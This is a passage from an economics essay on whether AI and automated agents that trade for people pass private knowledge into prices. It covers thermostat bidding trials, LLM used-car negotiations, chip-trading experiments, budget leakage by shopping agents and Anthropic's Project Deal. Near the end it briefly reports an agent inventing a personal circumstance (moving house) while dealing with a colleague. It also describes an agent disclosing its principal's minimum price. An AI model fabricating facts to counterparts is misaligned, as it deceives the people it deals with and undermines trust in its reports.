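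Suppose the average is $75 per megawatt-hour (7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour), σ is $25, and the owner wants 70°F. "Balanced comfort" has a k of 2 and lets the room fall to 65°F. If the room is at 68°F, it is two degrees below the target out of an allowed five, so the bid is 75 + 2 × 25 × 2/5, or $95.

The market then ranks bids from highest to lowest and supply offers from lowest to highest, and sets the price where the two meet. Lights, refrigerators and everything else the project could not control were entered at a bid of $9,999, which guaranteed that they would run.

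Finally, the thermostat turns the price into a new target temperature by applying the same rule in reverse. At a price of $85, the target for this home is 69°F. The room is colder than that, so the heating comes on. At $105, the target is 67°F, and the heating stays off. The room then cools, so the thermostat's next bid is higher, and eventually it outbids the thermostat of a neighbour whose room has just been heated.

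Other comfort settings give different results in the same room:

| Comfort setting | k | Lowest allowed temperature | Bid at 68°F | Bid at the limit | Target temperature if the price is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum economy | 1 | 60°F | $80 | $100 | 60°F |
| Balanced economy | 2 | 60°F | $85 | $125 | 65°F |
| Balanced comfort | 2 | 65°F | $95 | $125 | 67.5°F |
| Maximum comfort | 3 | 65°F | $105 | $150 | 68.3°F |

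Water heaters could not take part in this way because they had no thermometer that the project could read, so the project switched them off by lottery, with odds that rose with the price. On the middle setting, a water heater had a 34 percent chance of being off when the price was one standard deviation above average, whether its tank was hot or somebody had just emptied it.

### What the bid leaves out

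These bids are tied to recent prices rather than to any sum the owner has in mind, although they look like willingness to pay. Suppose a shortage doubles the average price to $150 for a week while σ stays at $25. After a day, the 24-hour average has caught up, and the room at 68°F bids $170 instead of $95, though the family is no richer and no colder than before. The thermostats therefore stop economising after about a day, whereas Hayek's users of tin go on using less for as long as tin stays expensive.

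When prices are steady, the rule errs the other way. If σ is only $2, a price $2 above average lowers the "balanced comfort" target by 2.5°F. Hardly anyone would choose to give up that much warmth to avoid paying an extra fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Hammerstrom and colleagues observed a version of this in the trial, where thermostats became more sensitive to small price changes when prices varied little.

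The designers had sensible reasons for the rule. It works unchanged wherever prices are high, low or rising. They also judged that few participants could say how warm they would keep a room at a given electricity price, but that anyone could choose between "maximum comfort" and "balanced economy". The ranking of the bids therefore reflects which rooms are cold and which owners said they cared about comfort. It contains almost no information about how much a family values warmth compared with everything else it could buy.

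### The trial on the Olympic Peninsula

The project aimed to recruit 200 homes and got 112. It divided them into four groups of roughly equal size. One paid a fixed price, one paid prices that followed a timetable, one paid the five-minute market price, and one was a control group. Each month, the project put money into an account for each home outside the control group, deducted the cost of the electricity the home used at its group's prices, and paid out what was left. Participants were promised an average of $150. The prices did not affect anyone's real electricity bill.

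Only the group on the market price, about 30 homes, had thermostats that bid. They shared the market with five municipal water pumps, several backup generators and some simulated ones. The project treated all of these as if they were on a single power line and varied how much electricity the line could bring in.

In more than 100,000 rounds, the line exceeded its limit once, for five minutes. The project estimated that peak demand fell by about 5 percent when the limit was 750 kilowatts and by about 20 percent when it was 500. It used the bids to calculate what the devices would have used at the average price, because the groups were too small to compare their peaks directly. Households contributed modestly, since the appliances under the project's control in price-responsive homes drew about 75 kilowatts on a line where total demand could exceed 1,200. Generators supplied much of the relief.

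The thermostats responded to local conditions. They moved heating into the early morning, when power was cheap, although nobody had programmed them to forecast prices. During a severe cold spell in December 2006, they reduced demand much less than usual. Hammerstrom and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because the reduction was needed to relieve the grid. By the responsiveness test it counts as a success, because the bids reflected the fact that nearly every room was cold and few owners had warmth to spare.

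The benefit to the households is less clear. Homes on the market price saved 27 percent compared with the control group, and homes on the timetable saved 30 percent. Comfort doesn't seem to have suffered. After the trial, 72 percent of respondents in all groups called their winter temperature "just right", against 70 percent of a larger group surveyed beforehand.

### TESS and other successors

A later, much larger trial used transactive control to coordinate 11 utilities across five states, according to BPA, the federal agency that sells hydroelectric power in the region. The *Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration Project Technology Performance Report Volume 1* puts the trial's cost at $179 million. The trial is less relevant to household knowledge because much of it concerned signals between utilities and the equipment they managed.

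The Transactive Energy Service System (TESS) again had household devices bid for electricity. Owners' preferences are programmed into thermostats, batteries, water heaters and car chargers as schedules of bids and offers. SLAC (2022), the Stanford-run national laboratory that developed TESS, reported a test in four Colorado homes, all in economically disadvantaged areas. It planned to add hundreds more homes within two years, though T&D World, a trade magazine, gave a lower target of 27.

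*Opening Up Transactive Systems* (Arlt, Chassin and Kiesling, 2023) describes the difficulty of adding a market in which household devices bid for electricity where customers already pay an ordinary tariff. One problem is that a household paid for using less than its expected amount, or baseline, gains by making that baseline look large. Its bids then reflect the payment scheme as well as its needs.

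Car chargers also need more information from their owners than thermostats do. A charger can measure how full the battery is but not when the owner has to leave for work, and a bid made without the departure time is close to a guess.

### Has the knowledge problem moved?

Kiesling and the engineer David Chassin, who worked on both projects, draw a general lesson from them in a 2026 paper with the philosopher Brennan McDavid. They make the full case for Kiesling's view that delegation moves the knowledge problem into the relation between a person and an agent. The person states some of what they know as preferences and limits, the agent's inferences replace some of it, and the rest comes out only when the person objects to the results.

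On this view, once agents can easily buy and sell for people, the hard part is stating and revising what one wants. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when an agent's interests differ from those of the person who hired it. McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin add that even a perfectly loyal agent acts for someone who is still finding out what she wants.

The term "super agent" treats the person and the agent together as the market participant. This is more useful than judging agents by their software alone, because two homes with identical thermostats can bid very differently if one owner adjusts the settings every month and the other has never opened the website. But the market receives one bid from the pair, and no one can tell from it how much came from the person, so the term can hide the gap between person and agent that the thesis is about.

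They treat trust as a design requirement that, like safety, should be specified and tested. They define it as the condition under which a person lets an agent act without being able to check each decision. It depends on things like clear interfaces, auditable records, and a safe way to fail. Without it, people watch and interrupt their agents so much that delegating saves them nothing. They also warn that one agent's failure can make people less willing to use others, and cite simulations by Imas and Krishnan as evidence that trouble can spread quickly among agents.

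Early in the Olympic Peninsula trial, a fault in the water-heater controls annoyed several participants, who then barred the project from controlling their water heaters. The project fixed the fault, but these participants did not try the more economical settings again, and the money on offer was too little to persuade them. Thirty-nine percent of the water-heater settings ended up at "maximum comfort", which did not respond to price.

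Participants also discovered some of their preferences by experiencing the results. To store heat, some comfort settings let the heating run up to 3°F above the desired temperature when power was cheap. Several people objected when their homes grew warmer in the middle of the night in winter. They had agreed to the setting, but probably had not considered how the extra warmth would affect their sleep.

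Besides moving knowledge, the devices put some facts into a price for the first time. These households had been paying their utilities the same rate at every hour, so a living room falling to 66°F at 7 a.m. had not affected any price they paid until a sensor's reading went into a bid. No person would have submitted 100,000 bids a year to do the same. The agent reduced the knowledge problem for facts that a device can measure.

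Unreliable connections and equipment were a bottleneck in the trial, in addition to the difficulty of stating preferences. Only 67 percent of the expected data arrived from homes on the market price, and the market left out any meter that had not reported in time. In the final survey, 64 percent of respondents reported technical problems with the equipment. Connections have improved since 2007, so the thesis probably describes today's agents better than it describes the trial.

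### A sick child and an override button

Suppose a family sets its thermostat to 65°F for the hours when everyone is out and 70°F for the hours when they are home, with "balanced comfort" for both. On a Tuesday in January, a sick child stays home with her father. At ten in the morning the room is at 65°F, the thermostat's target for that hour, so it bids the average price of $75. With the settings for when the family is home, 65°F would have been the lower limit, and the thermostat would have bid $125.

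At a market price of $100, this decides whether the heating runs. The heating is off, and the target has dropped to 62.5°F, so the room will get even colder. The sensor is working correctly, but the assumption that the house is empty is out of date. Whether anyone is home is a private fact that the father could have stated in five words if he had thought of the thermostat.

Every thermostat in the trial had a button that overrode the automatic response to prices. When the father presses it, the heating comes on and the missing fact affects demand, even though he never explains it, much as when the cook at the harbour refuses a crate of fish. Running a five-kilowatt heater for an hour at that price costs him only 50 cents.

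Residents could also override their devices while away from home. Jerry and Pat Brous, a couple whom Hammerstrom and colleagues describe as among the most eager participants, liked to go online from a picnic table in an RV park and turn on their heat pump and water heater because they were coming home early, a change of plan that no sensor in the house could have detected.

However, an override is a crude bid. If the market treats the heater as a load it can't control, it enters the father's demand at $9,999, when he might have been willing to pay only $200. This hardly matters for one home. But if a flu outbreak led half the town to press the button, a home with a feverish baby would have the same bid as a home with a mild cold, and the allocation test would fail among the people with the most urgent needs.

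An override is also easy to misread. The thermostats in the trial didn't learn from overrides, so they bid by the same rule the next day. An agent that did learn might wrongly infer from one override on a Tuesday that the family wants the house warmer every Tuesday. It could avoid this mistake by asking whether the change was just for that day or permanent, which would distinguish a change in circumstances from an error in the original settings.

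When the price of electricity was high, some of the project's clothes dryers beeped and displayed "Pr", and the user had to press the start button a second time. She then had to decide whether dry clothes were worth the price at that moment, and people find out what they want by making choices like this. Whirlpool, which made the dryers, concluded that they could not interrupt users too often. The price sometimes crossed the alert threshold several times in quick succession, and Whirlpool's engineer suggested that an alert should last for perhaps 30 minutes.

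### Settings that nobody revisits

Very few participants used their overrides. In the final survey, 55 percent could not remember which group they had been in, and Hammerstrom and colleagues call this "a strong endorsement" of controls that people can set once and forget.

An owner who never touches the thermostat may be comfortable, and an agent that needed constant attention would be pointless. But an owner who trusts the agent stops watching it, and is then less likely to notice and correct a setting that no longer fits.

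The settings alone don't show whether they reflect the owners' preferences. Two thirds of the thermostats in the market-price homes were at the middle value of k, the balanced setting on which the project had started every thermostat. That starting value served as a model prior, and nobody knows how many owners would have picked it if nothing had been preselected. If it was wrong for most of them in the same direction, the result was a shared error. But 82 percent of respondents said they had logged in more than five times to review or change their comfort settings, so many owners may have looked at the starting value and decided to keep it.

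The Brouses, who were more attentive owners, saw from the website that their water heater came on three or four times a night while they slept, and scheduled it to stay off. They also adjusted the comfort settings a few times as they found out what they could tolerate, and believed they had cut their electricity use by about 15 percent. These savings began when they looked at the records, since nothing had gone wrong to make them complain.

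Most corrections start with a complaint, which biases them. People notice a cold shower or a stuffy bedroom, but not that they would have been just as comfortable at 67°F as at 70°F, especially if they can't see what the difference costs. The project had hoped to show participants their account balances in real time but gave up because the balances swung too much with the weather. Thirteen percent of respondents had no idea how much they had earned. Both well-documented corrections in the trial, to the water heaters and to the night-time heating, made the devices respond less to prices. If owners correct only the errors they can feel, their devices will become less responsive to prices over time, even if the original errors were equally likely to go either way.

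## Used-car bargaining by written instruction

The thermostat owners on the Olympic Peninsula chose from a short menu of settings. People who use an agent built on a language model can write whatever they like, so they can describe what they want more fully, but they may also describe it badly. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra measured how much the writing matters by having people write instructions for agents that haggled over a used car.

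### One car and $4,000 to divide

The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry LE in the Chicago area, with 45,000 miles and no reported accidents. Without a deal, a seller could trade it in for $18,000 and a buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both better off than no deal, so they had $4,000 to divide. At $19,500, for example, the seller would gain $1,500 and the buyer $2,500.

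Each participant wrote two sets of instructions, one for an agent selling the car and one for an agent buying it. Imas and colleagues asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in various situations, and showed participants good and bad examples. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they wanted before submitting. Their bonus was one-thousandth of their average gain as buyer and seller, so an average gain of $2,000 earned them $2. Other participants took one role each and bargained for themselves in real time, also for a bonus based on their gains.

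eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, summarises the paper in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. It reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 bargained for themselves. All the agents ran on the same model, and negotiations lasted up to 12 rounds. The buyers' agents met the sellers' agents in a round-robin tournament, so one good result against a weak opponent would not make an instruction writer look skilful.

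The agents' deals did not cluster around one price, even though the same software bargained for everyone towards the same goal. According to eLLMo, the variance of outcomes was 16.5 percent higher with agents than between people, which means the standard deviation was only about 8 percent larger. Imas and colleagues are suitably cautious in calling the dispersion "if anything" greater.

The pattern of deals changed more than the spread did. About 35 percent of the deals between people split the $4,000 evenly, but only 14 percent of the agents' deals did, and some of the agents' negotiations left the seller with almost nothing. Switching to better models made little difference. (In Project Deal, an office market run by agents, the bargaining instructions barely mattered, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.)

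### What the percentages measure

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so outcomes would have varied somewhat even if everyone had written identical instructions. Imas and colleagues therefore asked how much of the variation they could predict from information about the writers or their instructions.

| Information used to predict the outcome | Share of variation explained |
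|---|---|
| Measured characteristics of the authors | 16.9% |
| The text of the instructions | 63% |
| Which person wrote for the buyer and which for the seller | about 73% |

The characteristics included demographics, personality scores, attitudes to risk and delay, and negotiating experience. To use the text, Imas and colleagues turned it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. eLLMo reports the 73 percent figure, which comes from giving each author separate averages as buyer and as seller and doesn't explain why one author does better than another.

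These shares overlap, so they cannot be added. If an agreeable person writes "be willing to meet halfway", her personality and her text both help predict the price she gets. The instructions were the agents' only information about the people who wrote them, so all of the 73 percent must have come through the text. The embeddings miss some of it, and personality tests and demographics miss most of it. The remaining 27 percent reflects chance in the model's replies and the effects of particular pairings.

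eLLMo describes the 83 percent that the characteristics leave unexplained as "systematic but unmeasured". That could be true if the 17 percent is a share of the differences between authors. If it is a share of all the variation, which is how eLLMo also presents it, then only about 56 percent is left for unmeasured differences between authors.

Some differences between people reversed when agents bargained for them. Women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained for themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. Haggling and instructing an agent to haggle apparently take different skills.

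### Machine fluency and specification hazard

In the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas and colleagues define machine fluency as the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it acts in line with one's objective. They find that it varies predictably with the type of person, and they expect it to become a new source of inequality. eLLMo uses the term for everything about an author's success that the measured characteristics do not explain. This is too broad because it also includes effort and lucky phrasing. Someone who ran twenty practice negotiations may have beaten someone just as fluent who ran only one.

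Fluency may partly depend on tone. MIT Sloan describes a February 2025 online competition in which people refined their prompts in practice sales of a used lamp, then entered their agents in a tournament with three other negotiations. Agents that showed warmth were better at reaching deals.

Specification hazard is the risk that an agent pursues a goal other than its principal's because the instructions are incomplete and the principal cannot see what goal the model is in effect pursuing. Imas and colleagues treat the prompt as a contract. Contracts with human employees are also incomplete, but an employer can fill some of the gaps by paying for results. A commission does not motivate a language model, so the principal has to get it to adopt the goal through words alone. In eLLMo's example, an agent told to "get the best deal possible" might take this to mean avoiding conflict or closing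 in as few rounds as possible. Imas and colleagues call the assumptions a model uses to fill such gaps foundation priors.

The car experiment measures only this hazard, which is separate from the problem of tacit knowledge because it exists even for a seller who knows exactly what she wants and could state it in full.

### When everyone has the same goal

Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal so that differences in taste could not explain differences in outcomes. As a result, the experiment cannot show whether knowledge about wants reaches prices. The rules set every buyer's limit at $22,000, and a long commute, a bad back or a dislike of Toyotas had no bearing on the deal. The differences that survived delegation were therefore in people's skill and in how they instructed their agents. Agents in a market could vary as much as the people they represent without conveying any of those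 people's local knowledge.

The experiment also bears on the Mises Wire argument that a deal between two agents reveals only what was already implicit in their objectives. The objectives were identical in every negotiation, and each author wrote instructions for both sides, so there was hardly any private information to reveal. Yet the price varied widely between the same two limits, so the objectives did not determine it. The price reflected whose instructions worked better, which does not help anyone decide whether to build, buy or repair a car.

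In a real market, prices would reflect both buyers' skill at instructing their agents and how much they want the car. Suppose two buyers deal with separate sellers, each of whom would accept $18,000. A nurse whose car has died would pay up to $22,000, and her well-instructed agent captures three quarters of the $4,000 gain, so she pays $19,000. A retiree who would like a second car would pay up to $20,000, but his agent captures only a quarter of the $2,000 gain, so he pays $19,500. Anyone who saw only the prices would conclude that the retiree wanted the car more.

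The nurse's price also responds less to changes in what she is willing to pay. If she moves to night shifts, when no buses run, and would now pay up to $24,000 instead of $22,000, her price rises by only $500. The same increase would raise the retiree's price by $1,500. Competition among buyers for the same car would reduce this problem.

The allocation test depends on how many negotiations failed. Imas and colleagues observed clusters of outcomes at zero and at the even split. For a seller, a gain of zero can mean a sale at $18,000, which gives the buyer the full $4,000 gain, or no sale, in which case neither side gets it.

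The practice negotiations are the most promising feature for the discovery test. In the experiment, they could teach people only how to write better instructions, but someone shopping for a car she wanted could also learn about her own preferences. She might watch her agent walk away from $20,500 in practice and realise that she would have paid it. To test whether local knowledge reaches prices, researchers could give participants different limits, change some of those limits after the instructions are written, and see whether prices track the limits.

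### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Someone who writes instructions in advance has no further say once the bargaining starts. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can stay involved. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, and assigned each player a private value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

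Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model. As an adviser, the model recommended a move, which the player could edit or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it moved for the player without asking for approval. Players could also choose not to use the AI on any turn.

Afterwards, 44 percent of participants said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while the rest wanted no AI. But groups seemed to do best with the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54 percent of the possible gains. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser. Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but it was no longer significant after they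 corrected for making three comparisons (the p-value rose from .033 to .10).

The paper attributes the difference to a "human filter". When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they changed it 29 percent of the time, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, only about 30 percent revised their offer. Players tended to prefer small, even swaps, though larger ones would have created more value.

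The data fit this explanation only partly. Accepted trades that the AI helped propose created almost as much value in adviser games (3.20) as in delegate games (3.29). The gap was larger for trades that players proposed without help, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved everyone else's, but they acknowledge that the better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. The adviser also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which may have led players to rush their own decisions.

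Because the experimenters had assigned the values, a player's edits could not add information about what she wanted. In ordinary life, an edit may be the only way for a private fact to reach the market, as when the father with the sick child pressed the override button. A filter that looks wasteful in the chip game could therefore let in local knowledge elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues defend the filter for a different reason. They argue that even swaps may build trust between people who will deal with each other again, which a nine-turn game does not reward.

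One proposal is a veto window, in which the agent holds each trade for a while before submitting it, unless the person objects. This would let people correct an agent with little effort. But they would see only the trades the agent proposed, and the agent could easily mistake inattention for approval.

### Telling the seller instead of the market

An agent can also pass on its principal's knowledge to the wrong party. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a man selling a car tells his agent that he would accept $12,000, and when the buyer asks for the seller's minimum, the agent answers "$12,000". An agent that could keep the minimum secret would avoid this mistake. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) describe a subtler leak, which can occur even if nobody has told the agent a number.

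In the experiment, a buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones by chatting with a seller's agent that had five models in stock, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. Some buyers' agents received a description of a consumer, such as a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" or an audiophile with an expensive listening setup at home. The researchers had assigned each description a willingness to pay between $50 and $500 but did not show it to the agent. Other agents received only a maximum budget and strict orders to keep it confidential. A separate AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

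The slope in the table is how many dollars the estimate rose, on average, for each extra dollar of assigned willingness to pay. A slope of 1 means the estimates rose dollar for dollar with the assigned values, and a slope of 0 means they did not rise with them.

| What the agent received | Average estimate for the $50 buyer | Average estimate for the $500 buyer | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the consumer | $88 | $510 | 1.00 |
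| The same, with clues to identity cut from the conversation afterwards | $91 | $486 | 0.93 |
| Description without any words about money | $142 | $520 | 0.85 |
| Confidential budget | $111 | $222 | 0.21 |

Removing every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions made little difference, because agents that did their job well still revealed information about the buyer through how they shopped. The student's agent deliberated over whether a better pair was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and did not balk at $399.99. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence.

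The near-perfect slope probably overstates what a seller could learn about a real person, because Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the estimator. The result shows that the model can recognise its own portrayal of how an audiophile shops, and that this portrayal matches what the researchers assumed an audiophile would pay. Three different descriptions of a $300 buyer led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. For a real buyer, much of the leaked information may be the model's prior about people like her, so a seller could still charge an audiophile who has just lost his job as much as any other audiophile.

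Alavi and Nozari also go further than their evidence when they conclude that no prompt can prevent the leak. They cut words from finished conversations, but did not try telling the agent to ask every seller the same questions, or to request the full price list and decide privately. An agent that did this would reveal little more than what it bought.

To see why it matters who receives the information, suppose a seller pays $40 for each pair of headphones and has five customers, who would pay up to $300, $200, $150, $100 and $50. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, $150 is the most profitable. Three people buy, and they gain $200 in total. Then the $150 customer takes a job with long flights, and the headphones become worth $250 to her. The most profitable price rises to $200. Everyone can see the increase, and a rival manufacturer may make more headphones without knowing about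 her job.

If the seller can read each customer's willingness to pay from a chat with their agent, it can charge each of them that amount. All five buy, so the market does better on the allocation test than before, but the customers gain nothing. When the traveller's circumstances change, her price rises from $150 to $250 and nobody else's changes. The market has responded to her new job, but only the seller knows it has. The seller could pass some of this information on by ordering more stock, as tin users did with a shortage, but here it would order five pairs either way.

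Personal pricing is the worst case. A competing seller could undercut the personal prices, and the seller in the experiment could not set them because its instructions allowed only a discount of up to 10 percent. But buyers who only suspect personal pricing still have a reason to tell their agents less, or to claim to be poorer than they are. The agent then has less information about the buyer, and less of it reaches the market.

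Alavi and Nozari propose three defences that all sacrifice some personalisation. An intermediary could rewrite the consumer's description as a generic query, the agent could present a different persona in each session, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. Pooling seems the most promising for preserving the information in prices. A seller that receives a pooled order can still see how many people would buy at $150 and how many at $200, but not which of them has started taking long flights.

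## Project Deal: an office market run by agents

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a test closer to an ordinary market than the used-car experiment, in which nobody had a car to sell. Sixty-nine employees at its San Francisco office let agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf, then met to hand over what the agents had sold. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

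### One set of interviews, four markets

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's standing instructions. Each participant had $100 to spend, and after the experiment received a gift card for that amount plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

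The agents traded in Slack, the office's messaging software, and their turns came at random. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language. Once trading began, agents could not consult the people they represented, and nobody had an override like the one on the Olympic Peninsula thermostats. Anthropic does not recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.

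The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and interviews. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and participants learned which only after answering a survey about all four. The parallel runs made it possible to compare what different agents got for the same item, which a seller in an ordinary market can't do because the sale happens only once.

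### A broken bicycle at $65 or $38

One participant was selling a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs. An Opus agent asked $75 for it, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65. In another run, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

The table gives the average effects of having Opus instead of Haiku. The price effects compare sales of the same item across runs.

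| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Approximate 95% range, from the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.9 to 3.3 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 points lower to 13.5 higher |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 higher |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 lower |

A couple of dollars mattered in a market where the median price was $12. Each price effect is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05, which is a fairer comparison than the median because a few expensive items can account for much of an average effect. The model probably did affect prices, but the ranges are wide, so the effect could be trivial or twice as large as the estimate.

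The interviews were the same in every run, so these differences cannot come from what people wanted. The asking prices also differed, so haggling cannot be the only cause. For a lab-grown ruby, the Opus agent asked $60 and the Haiku agent asked $40.

The better agent's price may also be more informative. Several agents wanted the ruby at $60 and bid it up to $65, whereas in another run the Haiku agent let a buyer talk it down to $35. If others would have paid $60 in that run too, the $35 price did not reflect their demand. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

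When both sides have the same model, the two effects nearly cancel. Replacing Haiku with Opus everywhere would raise prices by $2.68 through the sellers and lower them by $2.45 through the buyers, a net increase of 23 cents. This assumes that the effects add, and there was no all-Haiku run to check it. But if every seller in a market like this upgraded and no buyer did, the average price would rise by about an eighth, which would look like an increase in demand to anyone watching prices.

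A more capable model does not always bargain harder. In the simulated supply chain of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer using GPT-5.2 had an expected profit of $2,059, compared with $2,782 for one using the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The weaker model failed to close 15.4 percent of its deals and made irrational ones 11.8 percent of the time, but GPT-5.2 gave more of the gains to the seller. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise finds no consistently strong link between a model's size and its results.

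Training for bargaining can matter more than size. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller model with 30 billion parameters captured 18.6 percent of the available gains before such training and 77.0 percent after it. Training can also determine whether a sale happens. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained buyer of the same size reached a deal with a stubborn seller 40 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so less than 7 percent of the time. A price can therefore depend on how a developer trained the agent, and a principal is even less able to judge that training than the agent's general ability.

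### Why principals did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the Opus deals, but the difference was not significant.

Participants also ranked the four runs by what their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the run with Opus and 11 the run with Haiku, a split chance could easily produce. But with so few people, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant, so the survey can't rule out that people notice a bad agent somewhat more often than not.

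The 11 may have been right. The four runs produced 782 deals, or just under three sales and three purchases per person in each run. At $2.68 per sale and $2.45 per purchase, a Haiku agent would have cost someone with that many deals about $15. A book the participant had been meaning to read for years could easily make up for that. Without knowing what each item was worth to each person, we can't tell a participant who overlooked a loss from one who got things she liked better.

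Still, participants had a much better chance of noticing than ordinary users would, because they saw the results of all four runs. The bicycle's owner would normally see only the $38. A broken folding bicycle has no standard price, and if $38 is more than the least she would accept, she has no reason to complain. A cold living room eventually leads someone to adjust the thermostat, but she would feel no similar discomfort when her agent loses her $27.

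This also weakens competition between agents. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, describes users as trading off the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. People who can't see the quality will choose mostly on effort. In the survey, 46 percent said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. A service that replayed the same instructions with several models, as this experiment did, could help them compare the quality of the agents' decisions.

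### Asking prices got through, tactics mostly didn't

Some participants told their agents how to bargain. One wanted his colleagues to think him nice and "not a haggler", while another asked his agent to lowball at first. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, but that difference was not significant either.

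Tactics may still matter despite these results. The estimate for aggressive buyers is compatible with a saving of about $3, which is more than the advantage of having an Opus buyer. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. Researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

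In the office market, Claude interviewed everyone in much the same way, so clumsy and fluent writers may have ended up with similar instructions. That could explain why instructions mattered less than in the used-car experiment, where people wrote their own.

The asking prices are more relevant to what prices convey. They account for nearly all of the $6, so what sellers said about money did affect the final price, with each extra dollar they asked for adding perhaps 23 cents. This figure is rough, because people may ask more for better things, and the most overpriced items may not have sold. But it is some evidence that a private fact can still affect the price after a short interview and a week of bargaining between agents.

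### The second snowboard

When participants met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic remarks that a human probably wouldn't have bought the same snowboard twice, but finds it uncanny that Claude had modeled his preferences so accurately.

The agent was right about his taste but wrong about his circumstances, because he already had a snowboard. His owning one was a private fact, not tacit knowledge. But the interview covered what people wanted to sell and buy, so he had no reason to mention a snowboard he was keeping.

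Owning a durable good often suggests that a person likes that kind of thing, but also that his circumstances give him no need for another. If someone owns a snowboard, that is strong evidence that he likes snowboards and a strong reason not to buy him a second one. An agent that used purchase records only to learn tastes would buy unwanted duplicates more often as the records grew. To avoid this, it also has to use the records to track what the person already owns.

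Research on recommendations points to a similar gap. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past Amazon and Goodreads reviews, along with descriptions of the items. The model predicted people's choices about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. The researchers attribute this to reviews revealing a taste for characteristics that many items share, while a click records a single choice. But they note that preferences over single items can miss preferences over whole sets, such as a wish for variety. This was the problem with the snowboard, which was a good choice on its own but a bad addition to what he already had.

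One striking purchase is weak evidence that agents know people's tastes, especially since snowboarding may have come up in the interview. The book market offers a better measure. Participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat their agents put 61 percent of the pairs of books in the same order, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

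But this signal is much noisier than the ones in the concert example. Those would put 75 percent of pairs in the right order, and the best weight on the person there was 0.5. If the same bell curves applied to the books, agreement on 61 percent of pairs would imply a weight of only about 0.11. The comparison is loose because these agents ranked several goods for one person instead of bidding for one good on behalf of many people. Anthropic concluded that the book market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded.

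Asking better questions is difficult. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts 2026) describes a test by Visa in which 22 agents shopped for a simulated customer who volunteered only some of its requirements. The agents had to find out the rest by asking, in a reasonable time. For example, a television might have to work with a child's games console. The agents bought something suitable about 57 percent of the time, and the best two did so 82 percent of the time. A final check would have taken the snowboarder less effort than a longer interview, because he could have turned the purchase down at a glance.

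An agent with no circumstance to cite may also invent one. While arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. No money was at stake, but an invented move could have changed the price if the agents had been haggling over a sofa.

### A market with no human counterpart

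The agents could not pass the responsiveness test for anything that happened after the interviews. If a friend had given the bicycle's buyer a better one midweek, his agent would still have paid $65. Prices also changed when a different model did the bargaining, even though nobody's circumstances had changed.

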